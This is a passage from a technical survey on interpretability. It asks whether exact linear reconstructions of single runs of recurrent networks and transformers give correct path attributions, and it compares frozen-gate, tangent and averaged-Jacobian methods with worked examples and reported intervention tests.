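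For nonlinear recurrences, the depth needed depends on the precision of the numbers. If the number of digits grows with log n, some networks probably need a depth proportional to (log n)², which is 16 to 20 times more at these lengths. If the number of digits can grow as a power of n, some networks can simulate any computer program, and probably no circuit of comparably small depth can replace them. Both limits rest on open conjectures in complexity theory, such as that some problems solvable in reasonable time are inherently sequential.

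Merrill and colleagues note that (log n)² matches the time that Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found for predictable systems. The match is suggestive, but the circuit bound concerns the hardest networks at a given precision, while DEER is fast only for networks with a negative exponent.

Their main example of the difference is a task on a graph. The input lists the edges in order of their starting nodes, with at most one edge leaving each node, and the model must determine whether a path leads from a given start to a given target. For the edges 1→4, 2→3 and 3→5, a path from node 2 goes to 3 and then to 5. A nonlinear network can store the current node and replace it whenever the next edge begins there. Whether to replace it depends on the state, but the matrix in a linear recurrence can depend only on the input.

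They trained models on graphs with up to 100 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 300. All the models did well at the training sizes. On the larger graphs the nonlinear network stayed almost perfect, while the transformer, Mamba, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet (the last two are also linear recurrences) lost much of their accuracy.

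## If a linear model reproduces a trajectory exactly, are its path attributions correct?

The graph task shows how much a linear model of a single run can leave out. If a nonlinear network stores the current node as a number and starts from node 2, the edges 1→4, 2→3 and 3→5 give the states 2, 3 and 5. Three affine steps reproduce this run exactly:

```
h_1 = 1 h_0 + 0
h_2 = 0 h_1 + 3
h_3 = 0 h_2 + 5
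```

Unrolling them attributes the final 5 entirely to the last edge. The starting node and the edge 2→3 get no attribution because the zeros remove all earlier contributions. But starting from node 1 changes the final value to 4, and removing the edge 2→3 changes it to 2.

These steps are the frozen-gate linearization, which fixes each decision to keep or replace the number as it was made on this run. If the recurrence rounds the stored number before comparing it, the tangent linearization has the same matrices, because a tiny change to the number doesn't change the result of any comparison.

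### Four tests

Whether an attribution is correct depends on what we expect of it. Circuit analysis needs at least four things:

- The terms add up to the output.
- The network determines the terms, so they do not depend on how an analyst chooses to decompose it.
- The terms predict what happens when someone changes or removes an input or a state.
- The terms hold for other inputs too, or change with the input in a known way.

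A linear recurrence with fixed matrices meets all four conditions. A sequence of affine maps that reproduces one trajectory is guaranteed to meet only the first, and only if the offsets count as terms. If the maps reproduce the visited states, substituting each step into the next gives the correct final state, whatever the matrices are. The relative error that Smith and colleagues report for the JSLDS also compares only states, so a small error doesn't show that the matrices represent the right influences.

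### A gate with one unit

Take an update whose state serves as its own gate:

```
h_t = (1 − h_{t-1}) h_{t-1} + h_{t-1} x_t
```

With h_{t-1} = 0.5 and x_t = 1, the new state is 0.75. How much of it came from the previous state and how much from the input?

The frozen-gate linearization holds the gate at 0.5, and the tangent linearization uses the derivatives, which are 1 − 2h_{t-1} + x_t = 1 for the state and h_{t-1} = 0.5 for the input:

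```
frozen gate:   h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} + 0.5 x_t
tangent:       h_t = 1.0 h_{t-1} + 0.5 x_t − 0.25
```

The frozen and tangent models both give exactly 0.75. The past contributes 0.25 in the frozen model and 0.5 in the tangent model, which also has a term of −0.25 that belongs to neither the past nor the input.

Deleting the past by setting h_{t-1} to zero closes the gate, so the new state is zero and the output changes by 0.75. Neither model predicts this change. Both models attribute 0.5 to the input, and deleting the input lowers the state by 0.5. All three methods agree here because the update is linear in x_t.

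The tangent model is accurate for small changes. If we raise h_{t-1} from 0.5 to 0.51, the new state rises by 0.0099. The tangent model predicts a rise of 0.01, and the frozen model predicts 0.005.

Multiplying out the update as h − h² + hx shows where the leftover comes from. A derivative counts a product once for each of its factors, so hx, worth 0.5, is credited in full to both h and x, and −h², worth −0.25, is credited twice to h. The credits therefore sum to 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1, which is 0.25 more than the update. Freezing the gate counts each product once, but it requires us to choose which factor is the gate and which is the signal.

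The gap grows with the number of steps. If every input is 1, the credit of the starting state h_0 = 0.5 develops like this:

| Steps | State | Frozen-gate credit to h_0 | Tangent credit to h_0 | Change if h_0 is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.996 |

After three steps, the frozen model assigns the starting state less than half a percent of the credit, even though the state would have stayed at zero without it. The starting state matters because it opens the gate, but both linear models describe a run in which the gate is already open.

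### Many linear models for one trajectory

Reproducing a trajectory constrains the matrices very little. For any states that a network visits, we can choose any matrices A_t and set b_t = h_t − A_t h_{t-1}, and the model will reproduce the trajectory exactly. In a network with 64 units, each step gives only 64 equations for the 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 unknowns in an affine map.

The parallel algorithms produce such alternatives in practice, since DEER with the full Jacobian, quasi-DEER with its diagonal and Jacobi iteration with zeros all finish on the same trajectory. Consider two units, where u stores the current input and v copies what u held one step earlier:

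```
u_t = x_t
v_t = u_{t-1}
```

If x_1 = 3, then v_2 = 3. DEER's matrix has a 1 in the entry from u to v, so the path from x_1 through u_1 to v_2 contributes the whole 3. The diagonal of that matrix is zero, so quasi-DEER and Jacobi iteration end with the same model, which has no paths between steps and puts the 3 in the offset at step 2. The network is linear, so the 3 clearly came from x_1, but this model doesn't attribute it to x_1 even though its states are exact.

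Jacobi iteration does this to every network. Each of its offsets equals the state itself, and the final sum has a single term.

#### The same freedom in control theory

Control engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. To steer a nonlinear system, they often write its motion as

```
dx/dt = A(x) x + B(x) u
```

where x is now the state of the system and u is the control signal. *Numerical Solutions for Stochastic Continuous-time Algebraic Riccati Equations* (2024) describes this as hiding the nonlinearity in the coefficient matrices and then freezing them at one state, so that the formulas of linear control apply. In the procedure that *The State-Dependent Riccati Equation in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2025) sets out, the controller fixes the matrices at the current state, solves the linear problem, applies the answer for a short time and repeats this at the next state. Freezing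 the gates of a recurrent network is much the same step.

For a single variable there is only one such factorization, because A(x) must equal f(x)/x, where f(x) is the motion without control. With more variables there are many. *State Estimation and Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses the fact that if A_1(x) and A_2(x) both give f(x) when multiplied by x, so does any weighted average of them. *Set-Membership Filter for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems Using State Dependent Coefficient Parameterization* (2020) notes the same freedom in discrete time, which is the setting of a recurrent network. According to *Optimal Regulation of Nonlinear Input-Affine Systems* (2025), the method gives the optimal controller only for systems with one state variable, and otherwise its performance depends on the factorization.

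The one-unit gate has two variables if we count the input, and we can write it as

```
h_t = (1 − h_{t-1} + c x_t) h_{t-1} + (1 − c) h_{t-1} x_t
```

for any number c. Setting c = 0 gives the frozen gate. With c = 1 the past gets the whole 0.75 and the input gets nothing, and with c = 0.5 they get 0.5 and 0.25. Each of these versions is correct for every state and input, so even a model that reproduces all trajectories doesn't settle the attribution if its matrices vary with the state.

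The derivatives are the same for every c, because they depend on the function and not on how we write it. The tangent model's matrices are derivatives, so it meets the second requirement, that the network determine the terms. Matching the states doesn't guarantee that a model's matrices are derivatives.

### Why ReLU networks do better

In a PLRNN, unlike a GRU, the frozen and tangent linearizations use the same matrix, F_D. The tangent model's offset therefore has no curvature term and contains only the network's constant and the current input.

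The matrix F_D is also the only one that works throughout its region. One visited state cannot determine an affine map, but M + 1 states can if they do not all lie in a lower-dimensional slice of the space, and a region contains infinitely many such sets of states. An analyst who required the model to be right for nearby states as well as the visited one would therefore have to use F_D.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) recounts a 2019 observation by Mohan and colleagues that in image-denoising ReLU networks without constants, or biases, the output exactly equals the Jacobian times the input. Scaling the input by a positive factor doesn't change the sign of any unit in such a network, so the Jacobian stays the same from the input down towards zero.

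Predictions about interventions are exact as long as every state stays in its region. Removing a word or a state often breaks this condition, and then the credits can be badly off, as they were for the mark in the addition example. That example also has a problem with uniqueness. Let the gate be a stored number h_{t-1} that is always 0 or 1, let the input lie between 0 and 1, and let

```
h_t = ReLU(x_t + K h_{t-1} − K)
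```

For every K of at least 1, the unit passes the input on if the stored number is 1 and outputs zero if it is 0. For an input of 0.75 with the gate open, the credits are 0.75 for the input, K for the gate and −K for the constant. A network with K = 10 and one with K = 100 behave identically on every input they receive, but the gate's credit is 10 in the first and 100 in the second. Removing the gate's signal lowers the output by 0.75 in both.

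The sum also takes each D_t as given, so it doesn't explain how earlier inputs determined which units were on. If an input kept a unit switched off, the sum has no term for that unit, because its output is zero. This omission matters most near a boundary, as in the one-unit network with slopes 1.5 and 0.5.

### Averaging the Jacobian between two runs

A large change crosses many states, each with its own Jacobian, and there is a way to take all of them into account. Suppose a network makes two runs, with states h_t on one and h'_t on the other. Move in a straight line from h'_{t-1} to h_{t-1}, moving the input from x'_t to x_t at the same time, and average the Jacobians along the way. Write J̄_t for the averaged recurrent Jacobian and K̄_t for the averaged input Jacobian. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

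```
h_t − h'_t = J̄_t (h_{t-1} − h'_{t-1}) + K̄_t (x_t − x'_t)
```

with no error term, however far apart the runs are. Unrolling it expresses the difference between the final states as an exact sum over inputs, and each term splits into routes through units as in any linear recurrence.

Suppose two runs of the one-unit gate differ only in the past, which is 0.5 in one and 0 in the other. With x_t = 1, the derivative falls from 2 to 1 along the line between them, so its average is 1.5, and 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 is the full effect of deleting the past. The averaged Jacobian also corrects the credit in the one-unit GRU, where freezing the gates gave x_1 a credit of 0.068 although removing it had an effect of 0.313. The average derivative between the two runs at step 2 is 0.821, and 0.821 × 0.381 = 0.313. The tangent at the visited state has a derivative of 0.403, which would have given only 0.153.

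The model is exact only for this pair of runs. Computing it requires both runs, so it can't predict the outcome of an intervention that nobody has carried out. It can only divide a known outcome among paths, which is still useful.

The division of credit between the past and the input also depends on the comparison. If we delete both, the averaged Jacobians assign 0.5 to the past and 0.25 to the input, for a total of 0.75. But deleting the input alone lowers the state by 0.5. If we delete the input first and then the past, the input gets 0.5 and the past gets 0.25. If we delete the past first, it gets 0.75 and the input gets nothing. In this example, the straight line gives the average of these two orders.

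| Linear model of the step | Credit to the past | Credit to the input | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tangent | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Averaged, against a run without the past | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged, against a run without the past or the input | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

This averaging is called Integrated Gradients when it is applied to a whole network with an empty input as the comparison. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) lists implementation invariance among the properties of Integrated Gradients, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Frozen gates lack this property, as the choice of c showed. Integrated Gradients still requires someone to choose the comparison input.

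Liu and colleagues themselves use the ordinary Jacobian. They score each token of a prompt by the largest effect that a small change to it could have on some property of a language model's prediction, such as its confidence. These scores rank tokens but don't add up to the model's output. Liu and colleagues tested them by removing tokens from the input and measuring the effect, using six language models and two datasets. Two versions of the score did significantly better than established gradient-based methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. So derivatives at one input carry information about which tokens matter when removed, at least enough to rank them better than those methods usually did.

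### Linear models of whole transformers

The strongest case for linear models of a single run comes from transformers. Researchers have built linear models that exactly reproduce single runs of large language models, and have tested some of these models by intervention.

#### The detached Jacobian

Golden makes the whole network linear for one input by treating three kinds of quantity as constants during differentiation: the attention weights, the scale factors in the normalization layers, and one factor of each gated activation function. The resulting derivatives form the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix for each input token. Many open language models have no bias terms in their linear layers, so multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and adding up the results gives the output exactly.

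For the input "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction differed from the true output vector by about one part in a million with 32-bit numbers and one part in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. Golden reports similar matches for several model families, up to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian, which includes the derivatives of the gates, did not reconstruct the output.

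That precision is no evidence about the credits, because another choice of constants gives the same output. The SwiGLU activation in Llama 3 multiplies two branches:

```
Swish(W x) ⊙ (Z x),    Swish(a) = σ(a) a
```

Golden holds the Swish factor constant and lets Zx vary. One could equally hold σ(Wx) ⊙ Zx constant and let Wx vary. If Wx is 2 and Zx is 3, both choices give an output of 5.28, but the first attributes it to whatever produced the 3 and the second to whatever produced the 2.

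Golden states that the match holds only at the exact input. The matrices are very different even a short distance away, and each new sequence needs its own matrices. The paper suggests that this matters less for language models, because real inputs are always tokens and never points between them. But replacing a token changes the input by a large amount, and we want attributions to predict the effects of such replacements.

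A pilot experiment applies the matrices to other inputs. Golden took the detached Jacobian for the phrase "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer and mixed its output into the model's activity on new sentences. Qwen 3 continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper shows one such example for each of three models. These examples suggest that the matrix carries the concept, but they don't test the credit given to any token.

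#### Attribution graphs

The MLP layers are harder to explain than to linearize, because single units in them often respond to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) replaces these layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to something a person can recognize. Each feature takes the model's running vector at one layer as input and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

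The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. When it replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

To match the original model in all cases instead of half, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate model for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values and add the transcoder's errors back as constants, so every activation and output matches the original. The errors serve the same role as the offset b_t. They would make even an untrained transcoder match, because they make up the whole difference between its output and the original.

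The share of influence on the output that comes from error terms is therefore a better measure. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence traced back to the tokens and the rest to error terms. With transcoders that write only to their own layer, 37% traced back to the tokens.

An attribution graph describes this model of one prompt. Its nodes are tokens, active features, errors and outputs, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input. Inverting a matrix then gives the total influence along all paths, much as a pass of DEER does.

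The paths in an attribution graph depend on the type of transcoder. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. In two graphs for a single prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the shorter paths because they are easier to read, but note that the original model may contain a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers, in which case the shorter graph would be wrong.

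They say that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanisms, and compare their model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. This comparison is slightly generous to their model, because a first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope at its point, whereas the one-unit gate has a slope of 1 where its frozen model has 0.5. Frozen attention also has the wrong slope wherever a small change would shift the attention weights.

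#### Interventions on the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by intervention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, reversing the features for a final digit of 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, which would fit adding 9 to itself to get the final digit. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself. They also removed single features and compared the effect on later features with the influence in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72.

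Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the per-prompt model and the original respond to interventions. One layer after an intervention, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. As errors accumulated over later layers, the directions gradually became less accurate, and the sizes of the effects could become completely wrong. The researchers suspect the frozen normalization causes the errors in size.

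The perturbation experiments kept the attention patterns at their values from the undisturbed run, so they could not show what freezing had left out. In the one-unit gate, deleting the past while holding the gate at 0.5 lowers the state by 0.25, exactly as the frozen model predicts, but the state drops by 0.75 if the gate can move.

A graph also explains only the output it was built for. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built two graphs for each prompt, one for the next token and one for a probe, which is a direction in the running vector that indicates a concept such as toxicity. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the token graph always changed the next token but lowered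 the toxicity score only to 101.8.

For truthfulness, the first intervention lowered the score much less, from 41.9 to 29.8, and changed the token in a quarter of cases. In a smaller Llama model, it did not lower the truthfulness score at all. Most of these results show that the graphs pick out features that matter for the chosen output. Removing whole groups of features gives little evidence about whether individual paths have the right strength.

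#### Beyond one prompt

Some connections in the transcoder are the same on every prompt. If one feature writes to the running vector and a later feature reads from it directly, the strength of their connection depends only on the trained weights. Ameisen and colleagues found these connections hard to interpret, because features that are never active together can still be strongly connected. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together made more of them interpretable, but also changed which ones looked important.

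They had more success with the narrow task of adding two numbers below 100. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed features for sums ending in 5. So attributions can generalize when the set of inputs is small enough to check exhaustively. Connections that pass through attention are harder to handle because their strength changes with the attention pattern.

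#### Explaining the frozen part

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which the frozen attention patterns made the graph "essentially useless". Given a text about a visit to Aunt Sally, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a later mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, and doesn't explain how the model picked 1945.

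Suppressed features cause a similar problem. The model has features for declining to answer, and familiar names suppress them. A full explanation of a confident answer must therefore include these features, but they are absent from the graph.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to attention patterns. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights. The score is a product of the vectors at the two positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features, just as the input to a GRU's gate is a sum before the logistic function is applied.

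In the Aunt Sally example, the largest terms came from heads that attended to names, specifically names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in these heads' scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that if one head stops attending to a word, later heads take over. An experiment with frozen patterns would miss this and overstate how much the model depends on any one head.

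The extension's terms add up to the attention score but not to the attention weight. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word partly because the others scored low. Kamath and colleagues also switched to a different kind of feature to keep the number of paths through attention manageable, and as a result attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear. They warn that these attributions may be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt that produced them.

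## What have tests of path attributions in recurrent models found?

Ameisen et al. and Kamath et al. tested their attribution graphs by intervening on transformers. The equivalent test in a recurrent network is to change an input or a state, rerun the network, and compare the change in the output with the change the attribution predicts. For some recurrences the sum of paths is exact on every input, so part of this test follows from algebra. For others the sum is an approximation even before any intervention.

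### One matrix per character

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a recurrent network that is easy to unroll. The input switched affine network (ISAN) has no nonlinearity in its recurrence. It stores one matrix and one vector for each symbol of its alphabet, and the current symbol selects which pair to use:

```
h_t = W[x_t] h_{t-1} + b[x_t]
```

An output matrix W_ro then turns the state into a score for each possible next character. Unrolling gives these scores as a constant plus one term for each character read so far (and one for the starting state). The term for the character at step s is

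```
W_ro W[x_t] ... W[x_{s+1}] b[x_s]
```

As in a selective state-space model, this term depends on the characters that follow step s but not on those before it.

When each network could have up to about 1.28 million parameters, the ISAN predicted text about as well as two gated networks, a GRU and an LSTM. On Text8, a set of Wikipedia text that uses only 26 letters and the space, it needed 1.58 bits per character (lower is better) and they each needed 1.59. With 80,000 parameters, the ISAN was worse than the GRU, at 1.92 bits against 1.83. A linear network that used the same matrix for every character needed 3.1 bits, so the ISAN's accuracy depended on switching matrices between characters.

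Larger alphabets were harder for the ISAN, because it has to divide its parameters among more matrices. On the Billion Word Benchmark, where the network read text as bytes, the best ISAN reached 1.36 bits per character, compared with 1.1 for the best LSTM.

The terms show how earlier text affects a prediction. After "annual reve", the next letter could be the "r" of "reverse" or the "n" of "revenue". The terms from "reve" alone favor "r", but adding the terms from "annual" makes "n" the favored letter. Foerster and colleagues also made predictions using only the terms from the most recent characters. These predictions improved quickly as the number of characters increased from zero to ten, then levelled off.

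Dropping the earliest terms gives exactly the scores the network would produce if it started reading later in the text, from a state of zero. Deleting a character in the middle is different because it removes the character's matrix as well as its vector. Take a one-unit ISAN with two symbols, where "+" keeps the state and adds 2, and "!" reverses the sign of the state and adds nothing. The string "+!" gives −2, with a credit of −2 for "+" and 0 for "!". Deleting "+" changes the result from −2 to 0, as its credit predicts, but deleting "!" changes it from −2 to 2 even though its credit is 0.

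An ISAN also allows an explanation that covers every input. Foerster and colleagues trained one with 35 units to track how deeply two kinds of brackets are nested, up to five levels. The network had to output the nesting levels from one step earlier, so it needed some memory.

With no nonlinearity, one can rewrite the state in new coordinates without changing the computation, which isn't possible in a GRU. In well-chosen coordinates, 12 numbers held the output, 12 held the current levels, and the remaining 11 had no noticeable effect. The matrix for an opening bracket moved the marker for its kind up one level, stopping at five, and left the other marker unchanged. The matrix for a closing bracket moved the marker for its kind back down. Every step also copied the current levels into the output coordinates. The explanation consists of the matrices, so it doesn't depend on any particular trajectory.

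### Mamba as attention

Mamba's recurrence also unrolls exactly, as the first section showed. Ali and colleagues multiply the unrolled state by a further matrix C_i, which Mamba also computes from the input. This gives the output of one channel of a layer as y_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j, with

```
α_ij = C_i A_i A_{i-1} ... A_{j+1} B_j
```

Here A_k and B_k are the matrices of the recurrence at step k. The numbers α_ij form a matrix that plays the same role as a transformer's attention pattern, except that its entries can be negative and its rows need not add up to 1.

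There are too many of these matrices to inspect one by one. A small vision model based on Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads, and each channel's matrix is a sum with one term per state coordinate. Ali and colleagues therefore average over the channels and combine the layers into a heat map that gives each part of an image one relevance score. As a result, the scores no longer add up to the model's output.

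Zimerman and colleagues extend the formula from the recurrence to the whole Mamba block. A block also contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, an activation function, and a gate that multiplies the result. They write all of this as a single matrix:

```
H = G α S M
```

M is the convolution and α the recurrence. S and G are diagonal matrices that hold the recorded values of the activation and the gate. Mamba's activation function is the Swish, σ(a) a. S holds the factor σ(a), and the factor a is passed on as the signal.

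This linearization freezes the gate, so the credits depend on which factors are frozen, as they did for the gated activations in Llama 3. Freezing the output of the recurrence instead would assign all the credit to the gate.

#### Masking tests

Both groups tested their heat maps by masking parts of ImageNet photographs. They removed the most relevant pixels first, in steps from 10% to 90% of the image, and measured the model's classification accuracy at each step. If the heat map is right, accuracy should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. They repeated the test with the least relevant pixels removed first, where a larger area is better.

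A separate test compared the heat maps with outlines of the object in each image. The table gives the results for small vision models as percentages. Raw attention uses the attention matrices unchanged, rollout multiplies them across layers, and attribution also weights them by gradients for the predicted class.

| Formula | Heat map | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy of outlines |
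|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, recurrence only | Raw attention | 17.3 | 34.0 | 67.6 |
| Mamba, recurrence only | Rollout | 18.8 | 41.9 | 71.0 |
| Mamba, recurrence only | Attribution | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7 |
| Mamba, whole block | Raw attention | 13.3 | 47.7 | 67.7 |
| Mamba, whole block | Rollout | 12.8 | 50.0 | 76.4 |
| Mamba, whole block | Attribution | 11.4 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| Transformer | Raw attention | 20.7 | 40.8 | 59.7 |
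| Transformer | Rollout | 20.6 | 43.5 | 66.8 |
| Transformer | Attribution | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3 |

The whole-block formula did better than the recurrence alone in every comparison. When Zimerman and colleagues left out one component at a time, pixel accuracy fell from 79.6% to 70.0% without the convolution and 75.1% without the gate, but only to 79.3% without the activation. An exact expansion of the recurrence alone therefore misses much of what the block does.

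Comparing Mamba with the transformer is less informative, and Ali and colleagues warn against using such scores to conclude that one model is more explainable than another. In five of their six masking comparisons, Mamba lost accuracy faster than the transformer, whether the relevant or the irrelevant pixels were masked first. They suggest that Mamba may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

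The masking tests are interventions, but they test only the order of the scores, so they can't show whether a part of the image with twice the credit has twice the effect. They also don't test the route by which a patch affects the output. The outline test involves no intervention, and a heat map can score well on it by marking the object even if the classifier relied on the background.

Zimerman and colleagues also tested language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on reasoning questions. They report gains of at least 2.2% over the earlier formula on one masking measure and more than 10% on another. In their text, higher scores are better on the first measure and lower scores are better on the second, but the caption of their table reverses these directions.

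In another experiment, prompts written using attributions from a small Mamba model raised the accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter model on a sarcasm test from 44.5% to 56.2%. The earlier formula raised it to 53.1%. However, a hint can improve a model's accuracy without correctly describing how the model works.

### Patching a path through Mamba's state

Circuit researchers usually intervene on a model's internal values instead of its input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the standard method, activation patching. Researchers run the model on a clean input that produces the behavior of interest and on a corrupted input that changes that behavior. They then copy one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measure how much the output changes.

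Path patching lets the changed activation affect the output only along chosen connections, and holds everything else at its values from the clean run. *Towards Universality* (2024) applied it to Mamba on induction, the task of continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, the model should predict B.

The study patched the state of one layer at a time, just before the second A, without letting the effect pass through the states of other layers. Patching layer 17 lowered the score for B the most, patching layer 20 had a weaker effect, and patching most other layers had little effect. Within layer 17, patching an internal signal one position after the first B also strongly reduced the score, but patching it at other positions made little difference. Mamba's convolution could explain the delay, because it lets information about B enter the state one step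 late.

This is direct evidence that a particular layer's recurrence carries information from the first B to the second A. But the study found the route by patching, not by unrolling the recurrence, so it doesn't test whether α_ij gives the route the right strength. Holding the other paths fixed also hides how they might compensate, as it did with the frozen attention heads in Haiku.

#### Estimating many patches at once

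Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, so patching every state value of a 64-unit recurrent network over 1,000 steps would take 64,000 runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes an estimate that takes less computation, called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the output, averaged over several points on the straight line between the two inputs. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total credit from one layer to the next, and needs only one backward pass.

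The one-unit gate from the previous section shows why averaging gradients matters in a recurrence. Over three steps, the tangent linearization attributed only 0.031 of the 0.996 effect to the starting state. Averaging the gradients at starting states of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 gives 0.973.

This case is favorable because the two runs differ only in their starting state. For a state in the middle of a run, the points on the line between the inputs generally differ from the states that patching would produce, and the estimate can be worse.

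### N-gram terms in a trained GRU

The GRU has no exact expansion of this kind. The approximation by Sun and Lu from the first section, which linearizes the update around the zero state, gives a sum of terms of the form

```
A(x_t) A(x_{t-1}) ... A(x_{i+1}) g(x_i)
```

where A(x) is the recurrent Jacobian at zero and g(x) is the state that word x produces from zero. Each term depends only on the words from i to t, so Sun and Lu call it the representation of that n-gram, a run of n neighboring words. The approximate GRU is in effect an ISAN with one matrix per word, except that it computes the matrices from word vectors.

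Because A depends on the word, this expansion keeps the product of the state and the current word. The sentiment studies' expansion around a fixed point lacked this product and couldn't represent negation. In the toy language where "bad" scores −1, "not" scores 0 and "not bad" scores +1, the term for "bad" alone is −1 and the term for "not bad" is +2. Deleting "not" removes the +2 and leaves −1, the correct score for "bad".

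Sun and Lu measured the error from dropping the terms of higher order in the state. They started from the true state of a trained network, predicted the next state without those terms, and divided the error by the length of the true next state. On movie-review sentences, the average error was 21.7% for the GRU, 26.2% for the tanh network and 46.6% for the LSTM. Training with a stronger penalty on large weights reduced these errors to 15.1%, 17.1% and 33.3%, but it also changed the network. These are single-step errors, and Sun and Lu note that they can build up over many steps, particularly in the LSTM.

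Applying the final classifier's weights to the terms of a trained network gives each n-gram a positive or negative score. One test compared the scores of 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives with their scores after "not". In the GRU and LSTM, "not" generally reversed the sign. The networks did much worse with intensifiers such as "very", possibly because "very" appeared only 1,729 times in the training set, compared with 4,601 times for "not".

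This experiment compares the terms with English usage rather than with the GRU's behavior. If a GRU had learned to ignore "not", a correct attribution would fail the test. A more direct check would be to delete "not" from the GRU's input and compare the change in its output with the term for the n-gram.

#### Performance of the terms alone

Sun and Lu also tested the models they had trained from scratch in the truncated form on tasks other than language modelling. On IMDB reviews, the version derived from the GRU scored 89.6%, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary GRU. On the task of classifying the relation between two words, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 59.7, compared with 62.2 for the GRU.

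A model that used only the term for the longest n-gram, instead of the whole sum, did nearly as well on short review phrases (85.0% against 85.3%) but fell to chance on IMDB, so long texts also need the terms for shorter n-grams. Like the language-modelling scores, these results don't show that a trained GRU uses such a sum.

#### Exact sums for the LSTM

An exact sum is available for any gated network, but it has the same weakness as the frozen gate. Foerster and colleagues describe Murdoch and Szlam's method, which breaks an LSTM's output into a telescoping sum, as exact but not unique. Murdoch and Szlam justified the method by showing that decision rules built from its terms performed well.

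The simplest telescoping sum credits each input with the change in the state at its own step. In the one-unit GRU from the first section, the state went from 0 to 0.381 and then to 0.693, so the credits are 0.381 and 0.312. Setting the second input to zero lowers the final state by 0.625, about twice that input's credit.

The ParaGRU and ParaLSTM, the largest nonlinear recurrent models discussed so far, would be well suited to a cleaner test. A researcher could change one state value in a ParaGRU layer and compare the effect with the one predicted by a single product of derivatives. Danieli and colleagues measured speed, perplexity and accuracy, which do not show whether the two match.

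### Recurrence over depth

Looped transformers are also recurrent, but over layers instead of time. They apply the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. Each pass is one step of the recurrence, and the vectors at the token positions are its state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested whether an averaged Jacobian can follow information from one pass to the next.

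They compared three models:

- Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, applies all 48 of its layers four times. Its training requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token.
- Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has a core of four layers, which they ran 16 times. The core receives an encoding of the original input again at every pass.
- Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer with 64 different layers, which they used for comparison.

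The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for ordinary transformers, is the matrix of derivatives of a later state with respect to an earlier one, averaged over many prompts rather than between two runs like the averaged Jacobian in the previous section. Wang and Reid averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Multiplying a state by this matrix estimates its contribution to the later state, and the model's output matrix then converts the estimate into words.

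#### How far the average reaches

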